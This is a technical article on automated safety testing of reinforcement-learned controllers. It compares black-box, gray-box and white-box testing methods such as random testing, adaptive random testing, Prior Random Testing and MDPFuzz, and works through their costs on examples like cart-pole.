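# How Much Domain Knowledge Helps Automated Safety Testing of Learned Controllers: Black-Box, Gray-Box and White-Box Settings Compared

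## What the tester can know about a controller and its environment

A learned controller is a program that turns observations of a physical system into actions, many times a second, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Most controllers in the testing literature are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries out actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts its weights to increase the reward. Researchers have trained such networks to park cars, keep humanoid robots upright and land spacecraft, all in simulation. A well-trained network succeeds almost every time. Safety testing looks for the rare failures, which an engineer cannot find by reading the weights.

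Testers therefore run the controller in a simulator to find situations it cannot handle. Choosing situations at random is enough when failures are common, but it takes a lot of computing time when a controller fails only once in several hundred or several million runs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamTest* that a single simulator run can take tens of seconds. In automated failure search, which control engineers also call falsification, a program chooses which situation to try next. To guide that choice, it may use a rough idea of which situations are hard, a measure of how close the last run came to failure, the records of the controller's training, or the network's weights. Some of this information is much harder to get than the rest, and a developer can have all of it while an outside inspector has only one or two kinds.

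### A cart, a pole and a search loop

In the cart-pole task, a cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top. At every time step, the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling over. Four numbers describe the state at any moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network on this task and then tested it from chosen starting states.

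Lin and colleagues define a scenario by four starting values. The cart's position is between −0.9 and 0.9 and its velocity between −0.3 and 0.3, while the pole leans at most 3 degrees either way and turns at most 2 degrees per second. After the simulator sets these values, the tester does not intervene. The run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 from the centre, and it passes if neither happens within 500 steps. They drew 100,000 starts at random, and 226 of them failed.

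Failure search runs these parts in a loop. The search program picks a scenario, the simulator and the controller run it, the failure check determines whether a failure occurred, and the program picks the next scenario using what it has recorded from the runs so far. Some programs record only the starting states they have tried, while others record every state the cart passed through.

A scenario can include disturbances during the run as well as a starting state. In the cart-pole version in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), every run begins with the cart in the centre and the pole upright and still, so a scenario is the sequence of disturbing forces that the tester adds to the cart, one at each time step. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

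The choice of failure check matters, even if it looks obvious for a falling pole. Much of the earlier work on testing neural networks counted an inconsistent output as an error. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tested how such outputs affect a driving controller by forcing the steering hard left or hard right in a randomly chosen share of the video frames, across 1,000 ten-second runs. When they did this in 1 percent of the frames, no run ended in a collision; when they did it in half of them, 11.5 percent of runs did. A controller in a feedback loop gets many chances to correct itself, so the check has to be based on what happens to the car, not on single decisions.

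### Three aims of testing

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three things a tester may want. Write $x$ for a scenario, $f(x)$ for the run that results from it, and $\psi$ for the set of runs that satisfy the safety requirement. The plainest aim is to find a failure, any failure:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

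For the cart-pole controller, any start from which the pole topples will do.

A tester may instead want the most likely failure. This takes a probability model $p(x)$, which gives the likelihood of each scenario in real use:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Testers need to know how likely disturbances are because, in many domains, a search can always find some failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid the crash, and a search free to choose any disturbance will find it. Ranking failures by likelihood places such cases lower. Koren and colleagues add that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on that of every other failure. However, the bound applies only to individual failures, and many unlikely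 ones can still have a substantial combined probability.

The remaining aim is to estimate the probability of failure,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

that is, the share of scenarios that fail when nature draws them from $p$. The cart-pole count gives an estimate of 0.226 percent, but only for starts spread evenly over the permitted ranges. If the cart in service nearly always starts close to the centre, the true figure could be far lower or, with an odd controller, higher. A search that steers towards trouble spoils the estimate too, since it over-samples failures on purpose. Importance sampling repairs this by weighting each test by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution from which the search actually drew.

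The second and third aims need a model of how often each scenario occurs, built from data or expert judgement. Most of the methods that researchers have compared on learned controllers simply search for a failure, which doesn't require such a model.

### Black-box, gray-box and white-box settings

In a black-box setting, the tester can run the controller and observe the outcome, but can't see its internals or its training. For cart-pole, the tester would have an executable file that takes four numbers and returns "left" or "right". In a gray-box setting, the tester also has some information about the network or its training, such as the log of the training runs, a copy of the network saved halfway through training, or the value the network assigns to each of the two pushes. In a white-box setting, the tester has the network's weights, and can compute how a slight change in the pole's angle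 would change the relative values it assigns to the two pushes, then follow that gradient towards a mistake.

Corso and colleagues define a black box differently, as a system whose model is unknown "or is too complex to explicitly reason about". On that definition, a network with millions of weights is a black box even to the company that trained it. Their reason is practical, since engineers can prove properties of small networks from the weights but usually cannot do so for large ones. But a tester can also use the weights to compute gradients, even for networks far too big to verify. To judge how much access helps, it is more useful to define the settings by what the tester has access to than by what he can prove with it.

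### Access is not the same as domain knowledge

The labels black-box, gray-box and white-box describe the tester's access to the controller, though people often take them to describe how much the tester knows in general. In software testing, for instance, *Constrained Adversarial Learning and its applicability to Automated Software Testing* (Vitorino, Dias and colleagues, 2023) describes white-box testing as the case in which the tester knows both the domain constraints and the system's inner workings, and black-box testing as the case in which the tester lacks prior knowledge.

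Domain knowledge is what the tester knows about the task, the environment and the likely failures, regardless of how much access he has to the controller's internals. A tester can know that a fast start near the edge of the cart-pole track is harder than a slow one in the middle without ever seeing inside the network. He may also have the weights file and not know which starts are realistic.

A black-box method can still rely heavily on domain knowledge. Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, does not access the network, states, actions or rewards. But before the first test, the tester must estimate the value at which failure is most likely for every dimension of the scenario, and specify how much to trust each estimate. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a similar search, in which experts' knowledge of critical states guides the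 testing of a black-box system.

### The kinds of knowledge

Every method needs valid scenario ranges, and setting them assumes that a good controller could pass every scenario inside them. If the ranges allow the cart to start at the edge of the track at full speed, the pole will fall whatever the controller does, and the failure is no evidence against the controller. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a bug only when an optimal controller could have avoided it from the same start. Lin and colleagues published three reference controllers so that others could check that the failures they found were solvable.

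Many searches also need a local perturbation, a rule that turns one scenario into a slightly different valid one. For cart-pole, the tester adds a little noise to the four numbers and keeps them within range. Xu and colleagues use a parking task where 24 numbers encode the goal slot, the car's starting pose and which slots are occupied. The meaning of "slightly different" is less clear there, because filling one more slot may change nothing or may block the only way in.

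A search can avoid repeating itself if it has a measure of how similar two scenarios or two runs are. Lee and colleagues point out that when a state mixes variables of different types and scales, nobody can say which distance measure is right. Even cart-pole has this problem, since there is no natural way to weigh a degree of the pole's lean against a unit of distance along the track.

A guiding score is a number that measures how close a run came to failing. It could be the pole's largest lean during the run or the smallest distance between two aircraft. Testers often reuse the training reward. Unlike the failure check, the score has to distinguish between runs that passed, because the search uses those differences to move toward a failure.

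A tester can also guess where failures lie. Lin and colleagues base their guess on the task alone, by asking which version of it is hardest. For cart-pole, they choose the extreme values of all four state variables. In another standard problem, an underpowered car must build up momentum to get out of a valley. There they choose a start near the bottom with no speed, which is the middle of the range.

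Normally, only the developer has the training records. A controller trains on thousands of episodes, many of which end in failure, and the log usually records each episode's starting configuration and outcome. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a small network on these pairs to predict which new configurations will lead to failure. Xu and colleagues also use the step-by-step observations and actions in the log.

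A tester's access to the simulator's state can vary independently of access to the controller. Some searches must read the full state and restore it at will. One is the rapidly exploring random tree, which grows a branching set of runs into regions that no earlier run has reached. Other searches only need to reset the simulator and step it forward. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and Lee and colleagues describe a version that works without access to the state. It selects disturbances by choosing seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, without access to the disturbances themselves. The Stanford AI Lab suggests this version for organisations that do not want to expose any of their system's workings. It still requires domain knowledge, because the simulator's builder must have included a model of the disturbances for the simulator to output the probability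 of each step.

The last kind of knowledge is of the controller's internals: the values a network assigns to its possible actions, the activity of its neurons, its weights, and the gradients computed from those weights. Lin and colleagues cite two methods that use this information. STARLA, by Zolfagharian and others, uses the action values to summarise a run and predict whether it will fail. DRLFuzz, by Wan and others, uses the network's gradient to alter starting states.

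### What each method needs

Lin and colleagues tabulated what six methods require, and their comparison can be extended to searches that use the simulator's state, the training log or the network. CureFuzz, one of the methods they list, resembles MDPFuzz but rewards the search for reaching states that a small auxiliary network rates as unfamiliar. The quality-diversity search by Mazouni and others sorts runs by a two-dimensional description of the controller's behaviour. Every method in the table also needs valid ranges and a failure check.

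| Method | Domain knowledge the tester supplies | What it reads from the runs or the simulator | What it reads from the controller or its training | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing more | Pass or fail | Nothing | Black-box |
| Prior Random Testing | A failure-prone value for each dimension, and a degree of trust in it | Pass or fail | Nothing | Black-box |
| MDPFuzz, CureFuzz | A local perturbation; a reward that falls as danger rises | States and rewards | Nothing | Black-box |
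| Quality-diversity search | A description of behaviour; a reward | States, actions and rewards | Nothing | Black-box |
| Adaptive stress testing, seed version | A likelihood model of the disturbances; optionally a distance to failure | Whether a failure occurred and how probable each step was | Nothing | Black-box |
| Rapidly exploring random tree | A distance between states | The full simulator state, with the power to restore it or replay the path to it | Nothing | Black-box |
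| INDAGO | A way to vary configurations | Pass or fail | Starting configurations and outcomes from the training log | Gray-box |
| STARLA | Pass or fail labels for past runs | States | Action values; training data | Gray-box |
| DRLFuzz | A measure of coverage | Outcomes of runs | Gradients of the network | White-box |

Six of the nine rows are black-box, but what someone has to supply differs enormously between random testing and the random tree. Some needs appear only when the tester starts work. To give MDPFuzz and CureFuzz enough to learn from, Lin and colleagues ran 2,000 passing tests before the search began and did not count them toward the search effort.

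### One label, several meanings

Methods described as "black-box" differ in how much they observe. Koren and colleagues treat the whole simulator, including the environment, as the black box. Pang and colleagues also assume that the tester has no access to the controller's internals or the environment's transition and reward functions, but their method collects the full sequence of states and the total reward of each run. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a black-box setting, and records the state, action, reward and next state at every step. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls adaptive stress testing a "black-box approach" but adds a miss distance to guide it, which someone with knowledge of flight had to define.

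The term "black-box" is also applied to methods that need internal data. Xu and colleagues describe INDAGO and its relatives as treating the system as a black box, because these predictors map a configuration straight to pass or fail and ignore what happens in between. That is a fair description of the model but not of the tester's access, since INDAGO requires the training log, which an outside inspector seldom gets. Lin and colleagues class STARLA as white-box, although it needs only the action values and not the weights.

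The reward is the hardest item to classify. Pang et al. argue that their assumptions are realistic even for commercial controllers, because the environment computes the reward from states that any tester can observe. This is true of public benchmarks, where the reward function comes with the simulator. He et al. use the controller's training objective as their standard, but a buyer who tests a vendor's product in his own simulator may never have seen that objective. Such a buyer can observe every state but must still write his own reward function before running MDPFuzz.

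## Setting the baseline: random testing and the worth of a piece of knowledge

### What random testing costs

When a tester draws scenarios at random and stops at the first failure, his cost depends on a single number, the share $p$ of scenarios that fail. Each draw fails with probability $p$ whatever came before it, so the chance that the first failure comes on test $n$ is $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. Statisticians call this the geometric distribution, and Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004), in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, showed that it describes random testing in which the same scenario may come up twice. The average follows from a short argument. The tester runs one test, and with probability $1-p$ it passes and he is back where he started. The expected number of tests $F$ therefore satisfies

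$$F = 1 + (1-p)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{1}{p}.$$

This is the first-failure cost of random testing, which software testers call its F-measure. Many testers will need more than the average. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, which is still about 37 percent when $n = 1/p$. To bring it down to 5 percent, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

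With $p = 1/500$, close to the rate for the cart-pole controller, finding a failure takes 500 tests on average, and a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 1,500. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured a failure rate of 1 in 110,000 for a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. At that rate, the average is 110,000 tests, and a 95 percent chance takes about 330,000. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs, and a developer who ran 300,000 random tests would still have had a 6 or 7 percent chance of seeing no fall.

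Conversely, if $n$ random tests all pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below $3/n$. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the $3/p$ rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be 95 percent confident that its car is worth deploying.

### Why any saving needs an assumption

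Suppose exactly one of four possible scenarios fails, and the tester has no idea which. Trying them in any order takes one, two, three or four tests, each equally likely, for an average of 2.5. A program that adapts to earlier results does no better, because every test before the failure passes, and a pass gives no clue about which of the remaining scenarios fails.

Wolpert and Macready proved the general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it for a finite set of scenarios and a finite set of possible results. Averaged over every way of assigning results to scenarios, all searches that never repeat a test perform equally well. They also give the cost. If $n$ of $N$ scenarios fail and every arrangement of the failures is equally likely, then the expected number of tests to the first failure is

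$$\frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

For the four scenarios this gives $5/2$. When many scenarios fail, it comes close to $N/n$, which is the $1/p$ of random testing.

Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible problems, any search's gains over random search equal its losses when each is weighted by its size. A search that moves towards high danger scores therefore has no general advantage over one that moves away from them. Performance depends on how well the search fits the problems it will meet. Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in practice, but he adds that showing they aren't does not by itself justify a particular search. The tester has to say how failures are likely to be distributed and choose a search that suits that distribution.

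Physical systems have structure that a tester can use. The no-free-lunch theorem holds when every way of shuffling the results among the scenarios is equally plausible, so that a start right next to a failing start is no more likely to fail than one at the far end of the track. Igel and Toussaint show that a modest restriction breaks this condition, for example a limit on how sharply results can change between neighbouring scenarios. The scenario ranges for cart-pole are also continuous, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers except in a few extreme cases. The tester can therefore save tests, though how many depends on what he assumes.

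The theorem also covers only searches that learn about the controller from test results. A training log or weights file provides information from another source, and using it requires a separate assumption, for instance that the finished controller fails in the same places as it did during training.

### How much clustering alone can save

The most common assumption is that failures cluster. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) gathers the evidence from ordinary software. In one study it cites, Bishop examined faults in nuclear reactor control functions and found that almost every one caused failures in a single connected region of the inputs. Other researchers sorted failure regions into compact blocks, long strips and scattered points, and argued that points were the rarest. Failures in learned controllers may cluster less, since Lin and colleagues found both blocks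 and points in the ones they tested.

If failures cluster, then so do passes, and a new test should go far from the tests that have already passed. Adaptive random testing does this. Its original version draws a few random candidates, measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run, and runs the farthest one. On 12 numerical programs with planted errors, this usually cut the number of tests needed to find the first failure by 30 to 50 percent. Researchers then tried other ways of spreading tests out, such as exclusion zones around old tests or an even division of the input space, but none reduced the number by much more than 50 percent.

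*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) considers a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region, which is more information than adaptive random testing uses. The tester does not know the region's location and treats every location as equally likely. Even with this information, the best possible strategy needs at least half as many tests as random testing.

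The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let the scenarios be points on a line of length 1, with the ends joined into a ring so that the edges need no special treatment. Suppose the failures fill one arc of length $p$, where $1/p$ is a whole number $m$. If the tester places $m$ tests around the ring at a spacing of $p$, exactly one lands in the arc, and it is equally likely to come at any position in the running order. The tester therefore needs $(m+1)/2$ tests on average to find a failure, compared with $m$ for random testing.

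No other plan does better. A single test finds the failure only if the arc happens to cover that point, which has probability $p$. So the chance of success within $k$ tests is at most $kp$, and the chance that the tester is still searching is at least $1-kp$. Adding these chances up gives the expected number of tests:

$$F \;\ge\; \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}(1-kp) \;=\; m-\frac{m-1}{2} \;=\; \frac{m+1}{2}.$$

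For $p = 1/500$ the best possible average is 250.5 tests against 500 for random testing. For $p = 1/110{,}000$ it is about 55,000.

This lower limit holds whenever every scenario has the same chance $p$ of failing before testing starts, so it applies in any number of dimensions and, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues also report, to several failure regions at once. The even grid reaches the limit only if copies of the failure region fit together without gaps or overlaps. Discs don't fit together this way, so a tester who looks for a disc-shaped region saves less than half.

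Spreading tests out saves effort only because it avoids searching the same place twice. To save more than half the effort, the tester needs either some knowledge of where failures lie, as in Prior Random Testing, or more information from each test than pass or fail, such as a score that guides the search.

Adaptive random testing often falls short even of this limit. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, list the conditions that favour it: a low failure rate, few input dimensions, and a small number of compact failure regions. Otherwise, it can perform the same as random testing or worse. The number of distances it has to compute also grows with the square of the number of tests. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted faults and found the method highly inefficient once they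 counted that computing time. On one small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

Their objection is weaker for learned controllers, because each test takes much longer to run. With ten candidates per test, 500 tests require about 1.25 million distance calculations, which a computer can finish in the time one simulator run takes. For 110,000 tests the number rises to about 60 billion, and the tester should then compare the time needed for the calculations with the time needed for the simulations before choosing a method.

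### The break-even rule

Suppose a piece of knowledge makes the search $s$ times faster, so that the first-failure cost drops from $1/p$ to $1/(sp)$. Acquiring the knowledge also has a cost $C$, which might be an expert's time or the computing time to train a predictor. If the tester measures $C$ in test runs, meaning the number of runs he could have had for the same money or time, the knowledge pays when

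$$C \;<\; \frac{1}{p}\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

For an eightfold speed-up and $p = 1/500$, the limit is 437.5 runs. At thirty seconds a run, that is about three hours and forty minutes of simulation, so a search that takes a day to build would lose time unless the tester could reuse it. At $p = 1/110{,}000$, the limit is 96,250 runs, or 33 days of simulation, and even a predictor that takes a lot of work to build could be worthwhile.

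The rarity of failure matters far more here than the size of the speed-up. When $p = 1/500$, increasing $s$ from 8 to 80 raises the limit on runs saved by only 56, because a search with $s = 8$ already needs only 62.5 tests. Knowing the failure region's size and shape, where $s$ is at most about 2, saves up to 250 runs at the higher failure rate and up to 55,000 at the lower one.

Some knowledge also makes each test slower, for example when a program has to analyse the controller before it picks a scenario. If a guided test takes $c$ times as long as a random one, the limit becomes $(1/p)(1-c/s)$, and the knowledge saves no testing time once $c$ reaches $s$. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, found a similar threshold for a different goal. They divided a program's inputs into groups that either all fail or all pass, and measured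 efficiency by the time needed to check groups that together cover a given share of the inputs. Their ideal systematic tester never checks the same group twice. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90 percent of the inputs, this tester is slower than random testing once each of its tests takes more than about 41 milliseconds.

In practice, a tester knows neither $p$ nor $s$ when he has to decide. He can learn something about $p$ from random tests. If 10,000 of them pass, then $p$ is probably below 1 in 3,333, and an eightfold speed-up would save at least 2,900 runs, provided there is a failure to find. The speed-up is harder to predict, and he usually has to estimate it from experiments on other controllers. If the same knowledge can be reused for ten versions of a controller with similar failure rates, it justifies ten times as much effort.

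### Measuring what a piece of knowledge adds

Published comparisons usually set one complete method against another. The methods may differ in their local perturbation, guiding score and starting tests, so readers can't tell which of these caused the difference in results. To find out what one piece of knowledge contributes, the experimenter has to remove it and change nothing else. For adaptive random testing, Chen, Kuo and colleagues point out that if the distance measure always returns zero, the algorithm becomes a slower version of random testing. Any difference between this version and the original therefore comes from the distance measure. For a predictor trained on old failures, the experimenter can shuffle the pass and fail labels before training and run the search as before.

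The comparison also has to include preparation. On the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues' predictor cut the number of runs to the first failure by a factor of 3,100. But training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took 6, against 77 hours for random testing, so the gain in elapsed time was 61-fold. The 70 minutes of training correspond to about 1,700 humanoid runs, far below the break-even limit, so the predictor was still well worth training. Leaving out preparation distorts the comparison more when failures are common. With the 2,000 uncounted tests that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz received, random testing would find four or five failures on average on Lin and colleagues' cart-pole controller.

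Luck has a large effect on these results. In a geometric distribution the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so a random tester with an expected cost of 500 will often finish within 100 tests or still be searching after 1,000. Merkel (2024), in *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, a doctoral thesis from 2005 that his university later posted online, warns that accurate comparisons therefore need very large samples. Huang and colleagues give the formula for the number of repetitions $S$ needed to estimate an average $\mu$ to within $r$ percent:

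$$S = \left(\frac{100\,z\,\sigma}{r\,\mu}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With $\sigma$ roughly equal to $\mu$, an accuracy of 5 percent takes about 1,540 repetitions. Ten repetitions leave an error of about 62 percent either way, enough to hide a twofold improvement. Huang and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 1,000 repetitions, with an exception for very slow systems. Yet 46 percent of the experiments on real programs in their survey used 100 or fewer.

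Random testing takes an average of $1/p$ tests to find its first failure, where $p$ is the probability that a random test fails, so one large random sample is enough to estimate the baseline. In 100,000 random cart-pole starts, 226 failed, which gives an estimate of 442 tests, give or take about 13 percent. Every guided method in the comparison should use the same scenario ranges and failure check as that sample.

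Repeating the search on one controller is not enough either, since controllers trained in the same way can differ a good deal. Uesato and colleagues trained five humanoid controllers, and random testing needed between 60,000 and 180,000 runs to find a first failure, depending on the controller. For their five driving controllers, the range was 200 to 2,700. A speed-up measured on a single controller could depend heavily on which one the experimenter picked.

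### Choosing what to count

Counting the tests needed to find the first failure suits a tester who stops at that failure, fixes the controller and starts again. Of the 131 experimental studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 73 percent used this measure. Testers with a fixed budget can use the probability of finding at least one failure (the P-measure) or the expected number of failures (the E-measure). A variant of the first measure counts the tests needed to find the first $m$ failures, and F-time replaces the number of tests with total running time, including the time spent choosing tests.

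These measures can disagree about which method is best. Imagine a controller that fails in 1 of every 500 scenarios, with the failures split evenly among four separate regions, each with its own cause. A tester has 2,000 tests and four methods to choose from:

- He draws scenarios at random.
- He spaces the 2,000 tests evenly, close enough to hit each region once, and runs them in random order.
- He draws at random from a tenth of the scenarios that he thinks is dangerous, and which does contain one whole region.
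- He draws at random until something fails, then spends the remaining tests on small changes to that scenario, half of which also fail.

| Method | First-failure cost | Failures in 2,000 tests | Distinct causes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Even spacing | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Guessed tenth | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Changes to the first failure | 500 | about 750 | 1 |

A different method does best on each measure. The guess finds a failure soonest, small changes produce by far the most failures, and even spacing is the only method sure to find all four causes. An engineer who has to repair the controller would probably want even spacing, although it finds a first failure only slightly sooner than random testing does. Huang and colleagues report the same criticism of the total count, that more failures need not mean more distinct ones. Distinct failures are harder to count, however,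 because the tester needs a rule for deciding when two failures are the same.

Estimating the failure rate is harder still, because the search must sample every kind of failure, not just the easiest to reach. On the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a first failure 3,100-fold, but the number needed for a reliable estimate of $p$ only 34-fold.

### Running random tests alongside guided ones

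Wrong knowledge can be worse than none. If the guessed tenth in the example had contained no failures, a tester searching only there would never have found one. A simple precaution is to alternate guided and random tests. If the guided search alone would need $G$ tests and the random search $R$, the combined search needs at most twice the smaller of the two. However bad the guidance, the expected number of tests is at most $2/p$, which is 1,000 at $p = 1/500$ and 220,000 at $p = 1/110{,}000$.

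When half the tests ignore the guidance, good guidance helps less, and an eightfold speed-up can fall as low as fourfold. A tester who trusts his knowledge can run fewer random tests. With one random test in every ten, the speed-up is still at least 7.2-fold, but if the guidance is useless, finding a failure may take ten times as long as with random testing alone.

Uesato and colleagues recommend the even split for estimating failure rates. The tester runs both estimators in parallel, uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and otherwise uses the guided one. For failure search, they also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. One humanoid controller had learned to handle all of them, so they switched to random testing when the list ran out. Böhme and Paul's hybrid starts with random tests, which find new groups of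 inputs quickly at first, and switches to systematic testing when that is expected to find more per unit of time. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods or outperformed both.

Alternation limits the time spent running tests but doesn't recover the effort spent on preparation. A tester can reduce the risk of wasting that effort by starting random tests before he prepares anything. At thirty seconds a run, he can complete 1,440 tests in twelve hours overnight. His chance of finding a failure by morning is 94 percent if the controller fails once in 500 scenarios, but only about 1.3 percent if it fails once in 110,000.

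## Defining nearby and similar tests: local perturbations and similarity measures

A tester who finds one dangerous scenario will usually try a few more like it. A search program can do the same by applying local perturbations, which are small changes to an existing test, and it can use a similarity measure to calculate how alike two tests are. Whether these methods reduce the number of tests needed depends on how well they match the way the controller fails.

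### What a local perturbation assumes

Like adaptive random testing, a search by small changes assumes that failures cluster. To find the first failure, it also needs near-failures around the cluster, meaning passing runs that get worse as the scenarios approach the failing region. The search can then start from a passing run and move toward the failures. An isolated failing start whose neighbors all pass comfortably meets neither condition, so the search can find it only by chance.

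The changed scenario must also be valid and solvable, and ensuring this takes knowledge of the task. In the CARLA driving simulator, Pang and colleagues add random noise to the starting positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects impossible arrangements. The tested car starts at rest and other traffic will not drive into it, so it can always avoid a crash by staying still. For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they vary positions and speeds but cap the speed at 1,100 feet per second. In Bipedal Walker, a game in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, they start the course with a flat stretch and place another between any two hurdles.

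"Slightly different" is also hard to define in Bipedal Walker. The program stores each type of ground as an integer, and MDPFuzz perturbs the course by adding a small random integer to some of these values. But the values are only labels for things like pits and stumps, so adding one may change the course as much as adding three.

### How step size decides success on cart-pole

The cart-pole controller that Lin and colleagues tested fails from about 0.226 percent of the starts. If these failures formed a single block spanning the same share of each of the four ranges, that share would be $0.00226^{1/4} \approx 0.218$, and the block would cover about 0.39 of the 1.8 units of cart position and 1.3 of the 6 degrees of lean.

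Let the search begin from a passing start in the middle of all four ranges. In one dimension the block begins 5 percent of the range away, and in the other three it is centred on the start. The perturbation adds a random amount to each of the four numbers, up to a share $h$ of its range in either direction. If $h$ is below 0.05, a single change can't reach the block. Above that, the chance that the changed start fails is

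$$P(h) = \frac{\min(h,\,0.268)-0.05}{2h}\times\left[\min\left(1,\frac{0.109}{h}\right)\right]^3,$$

where the first factor is the chance of crossing the gap without overshooting and the second is the chance of staying in line with the block in the other three dimensions.

| Largest step, as a share of each range | Largest change in cart position | Chance that the changed start fails |
|---|---|---|
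| 2 percent | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 0.18 | 25 percent |
| 15 percent | 0.27 | 13 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.54 | 1.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.90 | 0.23 percent |

With the 10 percent step, a changed start is about 110 times as likely to fail as a random one. With the 50 percent step, every permitted start is equally likely, so the search becomes random testing.

These figures assume a well-placed start. A tester who changes passing starts at random, without knowing which of them lie near the block, does no better than random testing at any step size and much worse at small ones. With a 2 percent step, the chance that a point inside the block was reached from another point inside it is $(1-0.02/0.436)^4$, or about 83 percent. Those origins are failures, and the tester has only passes to work from. The changed starts therefore fail at only 17 percent of the random rate, and the tester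 needs about 2,600 tests on average to find a failure, compared with 442 for random testing. Lin and colleagues' measurements on cart-pole are consistent with this, since two searches that perturb passing starts both needed several times as many tests as random testing.

Those searches were MDPFuzz and its successor, CureFuzz. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced CureFuzz in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. They call perturbation size a critical factor but reused MDPFuzz's perturbation code unchanged, so their comparison of the two programs doesn't show how much perturbation size matters.

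### How MDPFuzz chooses what to change

A search that makes small changes to scenarios needs to identify the passing scenarios that are close to a failure. MDPFuzz does this with a pool of passing scenarios, called seeds, which it fills by random sampling for up to two hours.

For each seed $S$, the program then runs a slightly perturbed copy $S+\Delta S$ and compares the total rewards $r$ and $r_\Delta$ of the two runs. The seed's sensitivity is

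$$E(S) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta S\rVert}.$$

If the original earns 500, and a copy at a distance of 0.05 earns 380, the sensitivity is 2,400. If both earn 500, the sensitivity is zero. The program picks seeds with probability proportional to their sensitivity, so most of its tests start from seeds where a small change has already made a large difference to the reward. This works poorly when all passing runs earn the same reward, as they do on Lin and colleagues' cart-pole controller. There, a seed has a positive sensitivity only if its perturbed copy fails, and the published algorithm doesn't check that extra run for failure.

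The program perturbs the chosen seed and runs the resulting scenario. If the run fails, the program records the scenario as a failure. If the run passes, the program adds the scenario to the pool only if the run earned less reward than its seed or went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

To judge unfamiliarity, MDPFuzz keeps a density model, which estimates how common each kind of run has been so far. A run of 100 steps with 17 numbers per step is too long to model directly. Pang and colleagues use the fact that the next state in these simulators depends only on the current state and action, so the density of a whole run breaks into a product over pairs of neighbouring states:

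$$p(s_0,\dots,s_M) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

The program needs two models, one for single states and one for pairs of states. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. The program counts a run as new if its density is below 0.01, and then adjusts the curves to include it. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, the program adds a run with a density of 0.008 to the pool. The adjustment raises that density to 0.048, so the program will ignore similar runs unless they lower the reward.

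The alternative, comparing each new run with every stored one, took 157 seconds per test for a pool of 3,000 runs, while the density model took a constant 0.25 seconds. But the density model's running time rises steeply with the number of values in a state. On a simulated humanoid, Lin and colleagues measured about 553 seconds per test. At that rate, preparing the 2,000 seeds they wanted would have taken more than twelve days, so they switched the density model off.

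In 12-hour runs, MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes on each of five controllers. The highest count was for a CARLA driving controller, where 4.7 percent of the changed scenarios ended in a crash. Two hours of random sampling on the same controller had produced one crash, which suggests about six in 12 hours, though a single crash is a weak basis for an estimate. Pang and colleagues reported that the program found fewer crashes on every controller when they ran it without the density model. On ACAS Xu, this version found almost nothing new after the first four hours, while the full program found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight.

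### What happened when others repeated the experiment

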